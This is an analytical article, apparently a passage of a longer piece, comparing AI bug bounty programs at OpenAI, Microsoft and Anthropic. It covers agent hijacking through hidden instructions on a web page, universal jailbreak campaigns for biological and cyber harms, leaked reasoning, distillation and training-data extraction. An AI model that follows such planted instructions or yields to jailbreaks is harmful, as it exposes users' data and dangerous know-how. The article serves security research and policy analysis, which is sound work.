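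The threshold reflects how easily the triage team can confirm a finding more than how much harm the finding could do. If 100,000 agents visited the hotel's page and the hidden instruction worked on one in ten, the attacker would hijack 10,000 of them, and the finding would still fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch such attacks, but the triage team would have to spend more time on each report. If OpenAI applied the same standard to memorization, it would exclude a prompt that produced a private record on one attempt in fifty, even though an attacker who sent it fifty times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting the record at least once.

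The program also covers agents that perform disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and other harmful actions if the harm is plausible and material. Researchers can examine connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools and data, but must follow the terms of any third party involved. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex among the products OpenAI wanted people to test.

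Another category, account and platform integrity, covers ways to bypass controls on automated use, manipulate the signals that mark an account as trustworthy, or evade a suspension or ban. Reports of flaws that let users reach features or data beyond their permissions belong in the security program instead.

This category matters for model extraction, although OpenAI did not present it that way. Suppose a rival needs ten million answers to train a functional copy, and one account can obtain 10,000 a day. Collecting them would take 1,000 days, or one day if the rival could open 1,000 accounts automatically. Quinn reports that the program rewards researchers for finding ways to break rate limits, including bugs that allow mass account creation. A researcher could therefore be paid for showing how to get the accounts, even if OpenAI would not pay for a demonstration of the copying.

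According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's safety program pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues reported with clear recommended steps or mitigations, and OpenAI decides at its discretion whether to pay and how much. Google offers up to $20,000 before bonuses when an attack on a flagship product changes a victim's account or data. A researcher who can hijack both companies' assistants therefore has a financial reason to start with Google's. Quinn found that OpenAI had rewarded two safety reports in the first few days, paying an average of $500, but two payments are too few to show what the program normally pays.

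OpenAI may also reward findings outside the listed categories, case by case, if they involve "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2023, OpenAI excluded model problems as a group on the grounds that they lacked a discrete fix. A discrete fix is now a condition for each individual report, so a researcher can propose a specific repair and argue that it would work.

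Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are mild, such as rude language or information easily found with a search engine. Its broader exclusion covers content-policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which suggests that a bypass with serious consequences might qualify. A researcher who found one could submit it under the case-by-case clause, but OpenAI's flat exclusion of jailbreaks gives little reason to expect payment.

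### Why leaked reasoning is worth paying for

The remaining category, OpenAI proprietary information, covers "model generations that return proprietary information related to reasoning" and vulnerabilities that expose any other proprietary information.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes including abandoned attempts, before it answers. Developers often hide this text or show users only a summary. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* interprets the first part of the category as outputs that reveal this reasoning. That is the natural reading, but OpenAI's phrase "related to reasoning" could also cover other details of how it gets a model to reason.

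The commercial worry is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. During this training, the new model (the student) learns to predict each piece of the stronger model's text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. For a question x and a text of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, training reduces the loss

L = −[ln q(y₁ | x) + ln q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln q(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)],

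where q is the probability that the student gives to the token that actually comes next. If the stronger model returns only a five-token answer to a mathematics problem, the sum has five terms. If it also reveals 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the sum has 2,005.

Many of the longer text's tokens are easy to predict, so it does not hold 401 times as much useful information as the answer. But it does show how to get from the question to the result. A student model trained on it can imitate that method, including how the stronger model checks and corrects its work, whereas one trained only on answers has to discover a method for itself and may learn shortcuts that fail on new problems. For a company that has spent heavily on teaching a model to reason, the hidden text may be among the most valuable things the model can output.

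Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it, since a rival can still train on answers and summaries. A single leaked passage would be of little use to a rival, who would need thousands covering many kinds of problem. A method that reliably reveals the reasoning is much more dangerous than a lucky example, so it makes sense for OpenAI to reserve its best safety rewards for consistently reproducible findings.

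Researchers face a familiar difficulty in proving such a leak, because a model asked for its hidden reasoning may invent a plausible version that outsiders may be unable to distinguish from the real one. OpenAI can check by comparing the output with what the model actually wrote in that session. This should be much easier than searching a whole training set for a memorized passage, and may be one reason leaked reasoning has its own entry in the program.

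This entry also brings OpenAI closer than Google to addressing the functional copy. Google counts only the extraction of exact parameters as model theft, so leaked reasoning, which contains none, would not qualify. OpenAI will pay for a leak of reasoning, which would improve a functional copy, even if no one has built one.

### Where training data and model theft fit

OpenAI's announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty did not mention training data, memorized personal data, model weights or model extraction. Some findings of these kinds could still fit its general wording, most plausibly those involving weights. Weights are plainly proprietary, so a vulnerability that exposed them would match the second part of the proprietary-information category. OpenAI could also move the report to the security program, which covers conventional breaches and offers far higher rewards. OpenAI's wording, unlike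 Google's, does not require a complete set of parameters, so someone who recovered a single confidential layer, or a fact about the model's architecture, would have a reasonable claim.

The claim is weaker if the researcher used only permitted queries. OpenAI's wording on reasoning refers to what the model generates, but its wording on other proprietary information refers to "vulnerabilities", and a triager might decide that an interface working as designed does not have one. Help Net Security describes the category more broadly, as covering outputs that reveal internal reasoning or other confidential information. Under that description, how the researcher obtained the output would matter less than what it revealed.

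A functional copy fits worse under either description, because it imitates the model's answers without revealing anything that OpenAI stores. If its maker relied on leaked reasoning or a way around account limits, those flaws might earn a separate reward. But copying the model by paying for ten million ordinary answers matches none of the categories in the announcement.

The program's treatment of memorized personal data is the least certain. A stranger's phone number is private, but it isn't OpenAI's proprietary information. The agent category covers leaks of a user's data through a hijacked agent, and extracting memorized data doesn't involve hijacking one. A report would therefore have to qualify under the case-by-case clause. As with Google's exfiltration category, a strict reading of "user harm" would exclude a stranger who had never used the product. The researcher would also need to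 offer a discrete remedy. Blocking that phone number in the model's output would be discrete, but it wouldn't protect other people's numbers. Retraining the model without the record would be more thorough, but it is hardly the sort of fix the clause describes.

The security program's 2023 rule is no more encouraging, because it treats the output as content unless the researcher can show a verifiable security impact. A triager at OpenAI might well accept a serious leak anyway, especially one that affected many people, but a researcher deciding whether to spend a month on the subject cannot count on that. Under Google's 2023 criteria, the researcher would have known that extracting sensitive, non-public training data qualified.

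### Private rewards for biological-risk jailbreaks

OpenAI does pay for one kind of model-behavior finding, through private campaigns. For its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the company opened applications on August 25 and began testing on September 16. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that works across many forbidden requests. The prompt had to make GPT-5 answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

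OpenAI would pay $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answers with one universal prompt. The first team to get them with several different prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success. The larger reward for a universal prompt is reasonable because an attacker can use it on untested questions, while ten narrow prompts may not work on any others.

This design largely answers OpenAI's objection from 2023. The company set the questions and paid for a defined result, so it did not have to decide how many flaws a jailbreak represents. It also limited the two main rewards to the first success, which capped their total at $35,000. Engineers might still have been unable to repair the underlying weakness directly, but they would have learned that a particular set of safeguards had failed and seen the prompt that defeated it.

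On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later campaign, for GPT-5.5, into a continuing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has good reason to be selective, because a successful entry is a working method for getting dangerous biological information out of a widely used model. Selection also means that someone who finds such a method without applying has no automatic right to the reward.

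OpenAI describes these campaigns as covering "certain harm types" and gives biological risk as its example. The same design could work for memorization. A company could plant invented personal records in its training data and pay anyone who recovered one. It could immediately check whether a submission was correct, and no real person would lose any privacy. A model may retain planted records more or less readily than real ones, so the results would need careful interpretation, but they would be much easier to judge than a phone number of unknown origin.

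### The increase of November 2026

The largest change after the safety program's launch was an increase in the security program's rewards. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) reported on November 3 that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws had more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, Codex or the API can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The maximum base reward for an exceptional critical finding is still $100,000, but bonuses can raise it by as much as 72 percent.

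Researchers earn more for high-quality reports, and a five-tier loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to those in higher tiers. OpenAI also plans short campaigns, with their own bonus funds, for newly launched features. It applied the new payment ranges to reports still awaiting a reward and agreed to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. Pogorelec describes new payment ranges and bonuses but no new kinds of finding. OpenAI raised the payments while preparing an internal exercise in which outside researchers would use its models to test its defenses.

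Before bonuses, OpenAI now offers $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak, compared with $30,000 for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT and the $7,500 maximum reported for the safety program at its launch. These amounts suggest that OpenAI will pay well for a model problem when it has chosen the harm and the test in advance, rather than that it thinks model problems don't belong in a reward program. It has chosen both for biological risk but has announced no comparable test for memorized personal data.

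## Microsoft: severity set by how confidential the data or model is

Microsoft has written rules for both memorized personal data and functional copies of a model, neither of which has a clear category at OpenAI. Its severity classification for AI systems lists several things an outsider might learn by querying a model and rates each by how confidential the data or model is. The rating largely determines the payment.

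Microsoft opened its AI bounty program in October 2023 for the AI features of its Bing search engine, with rewards of up to $15,000 (Microsoft, 2023). In April 2024 it moved the program to Copilot, its AI assistant. The *Copilot Bounty Program* now covers the consumer version of Copilot on the web, in Windows and the Edge browser, on phones, and in WhatsApp and Telegram.

### Disclosure by inference

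Microsoft classifies these findings as inferential information disclosure, which covers flaws that let someone infer a model's training data, architecture, weights or inputs by using the model itself, for example through its legitimate interface. Ordinary information disclosure exposes the data directly. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, published by Microsoft, gives the example of a thief who takes a model's weights from a misconfigured storage account. Working out the same weights from the model's answers would be inferential disclosure.

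Microsoft resolves one of the difficulties with permitted queries by judging how much the answers reveal in combination. Under its rules, a flaw can exist even if every request was legitimate.

A finding counts only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", and Microsoft gives no figure. For membership inference, a figure would be hard to set, because the reliability of a test depends on who is being tested. Suppose a test flags a share t of the records that were in the training data and wrongly flags a share f of those that were not. If a share π of all the candidates were in the data, then

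P(member | flagged) = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π)).

An attacker with 10,000 patient files might use a test that flags 90 percent of the files a hospital's model was trained on (t = 0.9) and 1 percent of the others (f = 0.01). If the hospital trained on half of the files, about 99 percent of the flagged files were in the training data. If it trained on only ten, the test flags nine of those and about 100 others, so about 8 percent of the flagged files were in the training data. A researcher could honestly report either percentage for the same test, and Microsoft has not published a rule for choosing between them.

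### The ratings

Microsoft uses four severity levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. These are its ratings for attacks on training data and on the model.

| Finding | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership inference** | Moderate | Low | Low |
| **Attribute inference** | Important | Moderate | Low |
| **Training data reconstruction** | Important | Moderate | Low |
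| **Property inference** | Moderate | Low | Low |
| **Model theft** | Critical | Important | Low |

Microsoft calls training-data extraction "training data reconstruction." The attacker must produce a sufficiently accurate copy of at least one record that they could not have produced without access to the model. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a record and uses the model to infer the rest. For example, someone who knows a patient's age and postcode might work out the diagnosis. In property inference, the attacker learns about the dataset as a whole. For example, a bank might learn from a rival's credit model that a third of the loans in the training data had defaulted.

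The ratings broadly follow how much the attacker learns about individual records. A membership test reveals only whether a record was in the training data, so Microsoft rates it Moderate, below an attack that recovers a record's contents, which it rates Important. But an attacker can also recover contents with membership tests, for example by running an accurate one on all 10,000 possible endings of a phone number.

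Rating by type of attack can also give the same loss of privacy two different severities. The insurer in the earlier example learned a customer's diagnosis through membership inference, which makes the finding Moderate. If it had inferred the same diagnosis as a missing field in a record, the finding would be Important.

A separate entry covers input extraction, in which an attacker gets the model to reveal what another user typed. Microsoft rates this Important if the input was Confidential or Highly Confidential, and Low otherwise.

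### Which data count as confidential

The classes come from a document Microsoft wrote for its online services. Exposing Highly Confidential data, such as payment and customer data, would cause significant harm to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers. Exposing Confidential data, such as confidential source code, would cause moderate harm. General data are business data not meant for the public, and Public data, such as open-source code or announced financial results, are "designed for public consumption".

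This scale has more room for moderately important findings than Google's two-way test of 2023. Its definition of Public may also protect people better, because a home address on an obscure forum may be technically public without having been designed for public consumption.

The address has no obvious place elsewhere on the scale, though. Microsoft built the scale for data that a business holds about its own affairs and customers, while a language model learns from text about people who may have no connection with the company. A stranger's address is neither customer data nor, in any ordinary sense, business data. Microsoft allows case-by-case exceptions, and a sensible triager would probably treat a private address as confidential, but the researcher can't count on it.

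Surprisingly, Microsoft lists real-time location data as General, which would make a reconstructed record of someone's movements only Moderate in severity. It may mean locations that nobody can tie to a person, a condition it states for another example, a zip code, but not for location.

### The functional copy as model theft

The example of model theft in Microsoft's table is an attacker who uses only a model's responses to create "a functionally equivalent copy of the target model", whereas Google counts only complete and exact parameters as model theft. Microsoft rates the finding Critical, its highest rating, if the original model is Confidential or Highly Confidential. It rates attacks on training data Important at most.

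Microsoft's example is broader than the definition beside it, which describes model theft as inferring or extracting a model's architecture or weights. A functional copy need not reveal either. Because Microsoft says its examples are only illustrative, a strict triager could reject a copy that behaves like the original but has a different design. The more natural reading is that functional copies qualify, since the company's own example includes them.

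It is less clear how good the copy must be. In research on model extraction, functional equivalence usually means that two models give the same output for every possible input, which nobody can establish by testing. Suppose a researcher copies a spam filter and compares the copy with the original on 1,000 randomly chosen emails. If they disagree on 0.3 percent of all emails, the chance of seeing no disagreement in the test is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and it is smaller at higher disagreement rates. A perfect result therefore makes a rate above 0.3 percent unlikely, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

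A rival would hardly care about the remaining 0.3 percent. Microsoft's requirement of sufficient accuracy suggests that it would accept a close copy, but the company decides what is close enough. Researchers may also find it hard to gather the evidence within the rules, because copying a large model takes a great many queries and, in December 2024, Microsoft prohibited automated testing that generated significant traffic.

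### What a report earned in May 2026

Microsoft bases each award on severity and report quality. In May 2026, a high-quality report of inferential information disclosure earned $8,000 if Critical, $4,000 if Important, $1,000 if Moderate and nothing if Low. A medium-quality report earned $5,000, $2,500 or $500 at the three paid levels, and a low-quality report earned $2,000, $1,250 or $250.

Suppose a researcher found a prompt that made one of Microsoft's models reproduce a customer's support message, including payment details. Microsoft would class the data as Highly Confidential and the finding as Important, so a high-quality report would earn $4,000. If the prompt produced an internal design that outsiders could see only under a non-disclosure agreement, the data would be General and the award would be $1,000. A press release that the model had memorized would earn nothing. If the researcher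 instead made a functional copy of the model, and Microsoft classed the model as Confidential, the award would be $8,000.

Microsoft thus paid twice as much for the theft of a confidential model as for the recovery of a confidential training record. Google can pay three times as much for leaked sensitive data as for a stolen model.

The difference within Microsoft's own program is even larger. Microsoft rates a missing access check as Critical if it exposes another customer's sensitive data, and in May 2026 a high-quality report of improper access control at that level earned $20,000. Extracting the same customer's record from a model that had memorized it would have earned a fifth as much. Microsoft's top award for ordinary information disclosure was $12,000, which was also more than it paid for the inferential kind. If Microsoft rated both findings Critical, a researcher who found a confidential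 model's weights in an open storage account could therefore have earned 50% more than one who inferred them through queries.

There is a case for paying less for training-data extraction than for a missing access check. A missing check usually lets an attacker choose a victim and read the whole account, while a model reproduces whatever it has memorized, often with errors. An engineer can also add the check in an afternoon. These reasons support a lower rating for a typical extraction, but not for a method that reliably recovers many customers' records. Microsoft considers ease of exploitation when it sets severity, so it could raise the rating for such a method, although its published table stops at Important.

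### Complete and Not Complete reports

On October 20, 2026, Microsoft replaced the three quality levels with two ratings, Complete and Not Complete, based on the evidence in a report's initial submission (Microsoft, 2026). The company says complete reports let its engineers spend less time asking for information and assess flaws sooner.

The change can greatly reduce the award for an incomplete report. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* set a standard award for findings outside the company's specialized programs of $5,000 for a Complete report of a Critical flaw and $500 for a Not Complete one. For an Important flaw, the amounts are $2,500 and $250. Under the Copilot program's May 2026 table, a low-quality report of a Critical inferential flaw had still earned a quarter as much as a high-quality one.

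Several of the required elements are hard to provide for findings about training data. A Complete report needs a reliable, minimized proof of concept, and a prompt that reveals a memorized passage on one attempt in fifty may not count as reliable. The report also needs a technical analysis that includes the root cause "to the extent possible", which is a sensible qualification because an outsider can't inspect the training set. Microsoft asks for further evidence depending on the type of vulnerability, so much will depend on what it expects for these attacks.

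### When the top award fell

The May 2026 amounts were far below what Microsoft once offered for the same findings. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities* gives the original awards, which Microsoft doubled on November 19, 2024. These are the amounts for a high-quality report of inferential information disclosure.

| Severity | October 2023 | December 2024 | May 2026 |
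|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | $15,000 | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| **Important** | $6,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| **Moderate** | nothing | nothing | $1,000 |
| **Low** | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The top award fell by 73 percent. Under the current ratings, the award for reconstructing a confidential training record fell from $12,000 to $4,000. The award for membership inference rose, because it never rates above Moderate. A researcher who showed that a specific person's medical file was in the training data would have earned nothing in December 2024 and $1,000 in May 2026.

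The program's revision history dates the increase for Moderate flaws to February 6, 2025. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* explained that even moderate vulnerabilities can significantly affect security and reliability. eWeek gave membership inference and property inference as examples of what had become eligible for rewards.

The date of the cut is uncertain, but two entries in the revision history could account for it. On January 21, 2025, Microsoft added new vulnerability types to the awards section, and on May 16, 2025, it updated the award table.

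Press reports from between those dates support different conclusions. In February, Techzine reported that the program had grown from three types of flaw to 14 and named code injection and model manipulation as examples of those with the highest rewards. It did not name inferential disclosure, which weakly suggests that Microsoft had already reduced the award for it, since these were only examples. In April, TechRadar's *Microsoft is paying out some huge rewards for spotting AI security issues* described rewards of up to $30,000 in a program for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, Microsoft's business applications, and listed inferential disclosure among the flaws covered. If Microsoft kept its AI awards consistent across products, it had not yet cut the Copilot award, which would make May more likely.

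The May entry also fits a price change better because it refers to the table itself. Ordinary information disclosure was not among the 11 types that Techzine listed as new in February, but it had its own row by May 2026, so Microsoft must have revised the table after the January expansion. Microsoft could still have changed the prices for the old types in January, when it had to set prices for the new ones.

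Microsoft does not appear to have given a reason. The revision history records only that the table changed, and the February announcement presented the changes as incentives for broader participation without mentioning a reduction. The program's advertised maximum remained $30,000, so the reduction was not visible in the headline figure. In May 2026 that maximum applied to code injection and to deserialization flaws, where a service unpacks data that an attacker has tampered with, while model theft earned about a quarter of it.

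### What Microsoft excludes

Microsoft once treated a leaked system prompt as a vulnerability. When the program launched, eligible findings included revealing Bing's internal workings and prompts, according to MSPoweruser. The severity classification also originally had an entry for prompt extraction. Microsoft now states that the ability to extract a system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability", and the Copilot program excludes attacks that aim to leak one. Google, which calls a system prompt a preamble, accepted leaks under its 2023 criteria if the text held sensitive information.

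Microsoft also renamed model stealing to model theft in the classification. In September 2025, it removed model manipulation, which covered tampering with a model during training, from the Copilot awards to match a change in the classification.

Content issues are model-behavior findings such as hate speech, false information or help with chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft decides whether each report is in scope for investigation but gives it no severity rating, and its bounty rules exclude all content issues from payment. Researchers can still submit these reports through Microsoft's normal portal by selecting "AI derived harm", so the security team that handles paid reports receives them too. However, Microsoft directs people to other channels for material involving the sexual exploitation of children.

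The criteria for dangerous content are fairly demanding. Output about weapons should contain information that isn't readily available to the public, and a report of malicious use should show that the model significantly reduces the effort or expertise needed to cause harm. A researcher could meet these standards with a serious jailbreak and still receive no money, whereas OpenAI's private campaigns on biological risk offer payment.

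Microsoft also declines to pay for flaws that are already public. If a researcher uses a published method to recover a new customer's record from Copilot, Microsoft could reasonably pay or decline, because only the method was already public.

Microsoft's general guidelines are inconsistent about whether issues the company already knows about are eligible. The eligibility criteria require a vulnerability that Microsoft did not already know about. Under the FAQ on the same page, the first outside report remains eligible even if Microsoft knew about the issue internally, provided it had not yet released a fix. Because memorization is a well-known weakness, which rule Microsoft applies could determine whether anyone gets paid for reporting it.

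Another exclusion could rule out payment for training-data extraction altogether. The Copilot program does not usually pay for patterns or categories of vulnerability "for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". This makes sense when one project will fix many similar flaws, since Microsoft would otherwise pay for each one reported during the work. But a company may work on reducing memorization for years. Microsoft does not list the affected categories in the program's rules, so a researcher may learn of such a project only when the company rejects their report.

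### A Microsoft product running another company's model

Under the remaining exclusion, researchers should report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model directly to OpenAI. Microsoft added this rule between December 2024 and May 2026. It matters a lot because Microsoft has built much of Copilot on other companies' models.

Microsoft keeps changing the mix of models in its products. In July 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was routing some app features to its own MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In September, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Adds New AI Models and Auto-Routing* (rquickenden, 2026), it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to the workplace version of Copilot. Either the user or Copilot can choose the model for a task.

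A functional copy of the model behind a Copilot feature is a Critical finding if the model is one of Microsoft's confidential ones, and a high-quality report of it would have earned $8,000 in May 2026. If the model is OpenAI's, the researcher must report the copy to OpenAI, whose announced categories don't cover a copy made from ordinary answers. Similarly, a memorized customer record would have earned $4,000 if it came from a Microsoft model and perhaps nothing if it came from OpenAI's. Where Copilot selects the model automatically, the researcher may not know which rules apply until the work is done. Microsoft can presumably check which model was used, because it asks for the conversation's ID in each report.

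This is partly reasonable, because only OpenAI can retrain its model and it would make little sense for two companies to pay for the same flaw. But Microsoft controls the product around the model. If a Copilot feature returned needless numerical detail that made an OpenAI model easier to copy, Microsoft could remove that detail itself, and the researcher could argue that the flaw was in Copilot. The origin of a memorized record can be just as unclear. If Microsoft had trained an OpenAI model further on its own customers' messages and the model then repeated one, an OpenAI model would be leaking Microsoft's data.

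The rule also seems inconsistent with Microsoft's broader policy. Microsoft announced in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) that a critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable effect on its online services could earn an award regardless of who owned the code. It also promised to pay for flaws in third-party code where no other bounty existed. By August 2026, the policy had led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.

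On its face, this could help a researcher whose finding OpenAI's programs don't cover. Microsoft excludes third-party vulnerabilities "covered under an existing external bounty program", and a finding that OpenAI won't pay for is arguably not covered. It might then earn Microsoft's standard award. The effects eligible for that award include information disclosure, but inferential disclosure isn't specifically listed. However, the Copilot program's own rules direct the researcher to OpenAI, and those rules override the general terms if the two conflict.

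A flaw in third-party software is eligible for a Microsoft bounty only if it has not been reported to the affected vendor. A researcher who goes to OpenAI first, as the Copilot rules require, could therefore receive nothing there and no longer qualify at Microsoft. Going to Microsoft first seems safer because Microsoft reviews every submission case by case, but it would break the Copilot rules.

The Copilot program's May 2026 rules have no equivalent line for Anthropic's models, so the general terms would apply. Anthropic has its own bounties, and the outcome would again depend on whether they cover the particular finding. Microsoft ran a separate program for the workplace version of Copilot, with the same $8,000 and $4,000 awards for high-quality reports of inferential disclosure and no rule about OpenAI's models. But Microsoft limited it to participants in a hacking event and closed it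 on March 18, 2026.

Permission to test is a separate problem from payment. Under its safe harbor, Microsoft promises not to pursue researchers for good-faith violations of its bounty terms, but it cannot make that promise for anyone else. Someone who sends a million queries to Copilot to copy OpenAI's model is protected from Microsoft at most, and would need to check OpenAI's terms for protection from OpenAI. Microsoft advises researchers to ask before doing anything its policy may not cover, which is difficult when they can't tell whose model they are testing.

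## Anthropic, Meta and the wider industry

Rewards for finding flaws in Claude, Anthropic's model family, depend largely on the company's own programs. Anthropic was paying for reports of unwanted model behavior about a year before OpenAI began its campaigns on biological risk, and it keeps those rewards separate from an ordinary security bounty. Meta, by contrast, sends reports of harmful output to a feedback form but lists training-data extraction in its bounty rules.

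### Rewards for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic first ran an invitation-only program on HackerOne that paid for reports of safety problems in its released models. In August 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot output. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's existing program, unless Axios wasn't counting private ones, but such programs were clearly rare.

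The new rewards were for breaking safeguards Anthropic had not yet released. The 183 active participants attacked a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that follows a list of principles to decide which content to block. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and let them use any technique. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model gave a detailed answer to all ten.

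This is a strict test. With one attempt at each question, a method that works 90 percent of the time would get all ten answers only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), assuming its successes are independent. Participants could try again, so a good method would probably pass eventually, but one lucky answer would earn nothing. Anthropic and HackerOne also ran a challenge on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described in HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

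In May 2025 the maximum bounty rose to $25,000. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), participants attacked an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until May 18, and on May 22 Anthropic moved them to a successor program for Claude Opus 4. Although most bounty programs reject flaws that are already public, Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or public forums, if the jailbreaks could elicit information about biological threats. The announcement did not promise to pay for these reports.

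### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic opened another HackerOne program in mid-2026 for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. The program followed a dispute over a single finding. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of the report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 12, three days after their release. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

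In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It trained a new classifier anyway, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The work took less than three weeks and did not require repairing the model itself. But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust and, like Piao and colleagues, expects people to find more jailbreaks.

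To rank such findings, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with its industry partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task the technique works on
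- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The total gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and classify the finding as informational.

One of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else could have would be serious. If the same jailbreak produced the same answer today, it would rate 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would score very low, perhaps 0, even though it led to the suspension of two models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in low ratings for jailbreaks of its own products, and the government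 evidently considered the finding more serious at first. An agreed scale would at least have made their disagreement more specific.

Anthropic's scale is unusual because it lists the lack of a near-term remedy as a reason to *raise* a jailbreak's severity. OpenAI's case-by-case clause, by contrast, rewards a finding only if it has a discrete remedy. Anthropic's approach makes sense for a measure of danger, since a vulnerability does more damage the longer it stays open. If a company applied the same principle to memorization, the difficulty of removing a record from a trained model would count in the researcher's favor.

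Discoverability is a more awkward basis for payment. A technique gets the full score if it is already public, and zero if it took months of specialist work and a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Rewards that followed the scale exactly would penalize discretion. Anthropic's description of the program includes no reward amounts, so the company may set them differently. It excludes methods that reveal Claude's system prompts because it publishes those prompts.

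### Extraction under Anthropic's security rules

None of these jailbreak programs covers training-data extraction or model extraction. Anthropic also runs a security bounty on HackerOne. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure program and directed all reports to the bounty. Neither kind of extraction appears in the bounty's rules of that date. The rules limit the program to vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code and exclude "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email reports of jailbreaks and other safety problems to a separate address and offers no payment for reports sent there.

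As with OpenAI's 2023 rule, the exclusion probably covers a memorized phone number, and a researcher would struggle to point to a flaw in Anthropic's code. A misconfigured server that exposed Claude's weights would qualify as an infrastructure flaw. Building a working copy of Claude from its ordinary answers would fit neither the exclusion nor the definition of an infrastructure flaw, since it isn't a complaint about what the model wrote and exploits no faulty code.

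The change of program removed one obstacle to extraction research. The old disclosure rules excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" as well as content issues, which ruled out extraction research because of its method, regardless of what it recovered. The bounty rules have no such line. A researcher who showed that an interface returned unnecessary numerical detail, and used it to recover part of a model, could now argue that the interface was the flaw.

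Other rules would keep the reward small or make the work difficult. Anthropic pays one bounty for multiple vulnerabilities with a single underlying cause, and it could reasonably treat all of a model's memorized phone numbers that way. If a report leads only to a new warning in the documentation, Anthropic usually awards $100, at its discretion. Researchers must not keep any collected data or use tools that generate substantial traffic. Extraction research usually involves both, and Anthropic's safe harbor depends on a good-faith effort to follow the rules.

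In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about Anthropic's or OpenAI's reporting options, or which option applied to which flaw. Anthropic's HackerOne form itself was short, with only five required fields, and was one of three in the comparison that allowed anonymous reports.

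### Deadlines and unanswered email

In November 2026, Anthropic changed its disclosure policy for vulnerabilities it discovers in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws, and to 45 for all others. The policy does not govern reports about Claude.

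Anthropic now gives other companies 30 days to deal with a critical flaw, but it sets itself no deadline for flaws reported through its own bounty. It says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, yet asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may. Companies have good reasons to want control over the timing of disclosure, and Anthropic does promise to acknowledge reports within three business days.

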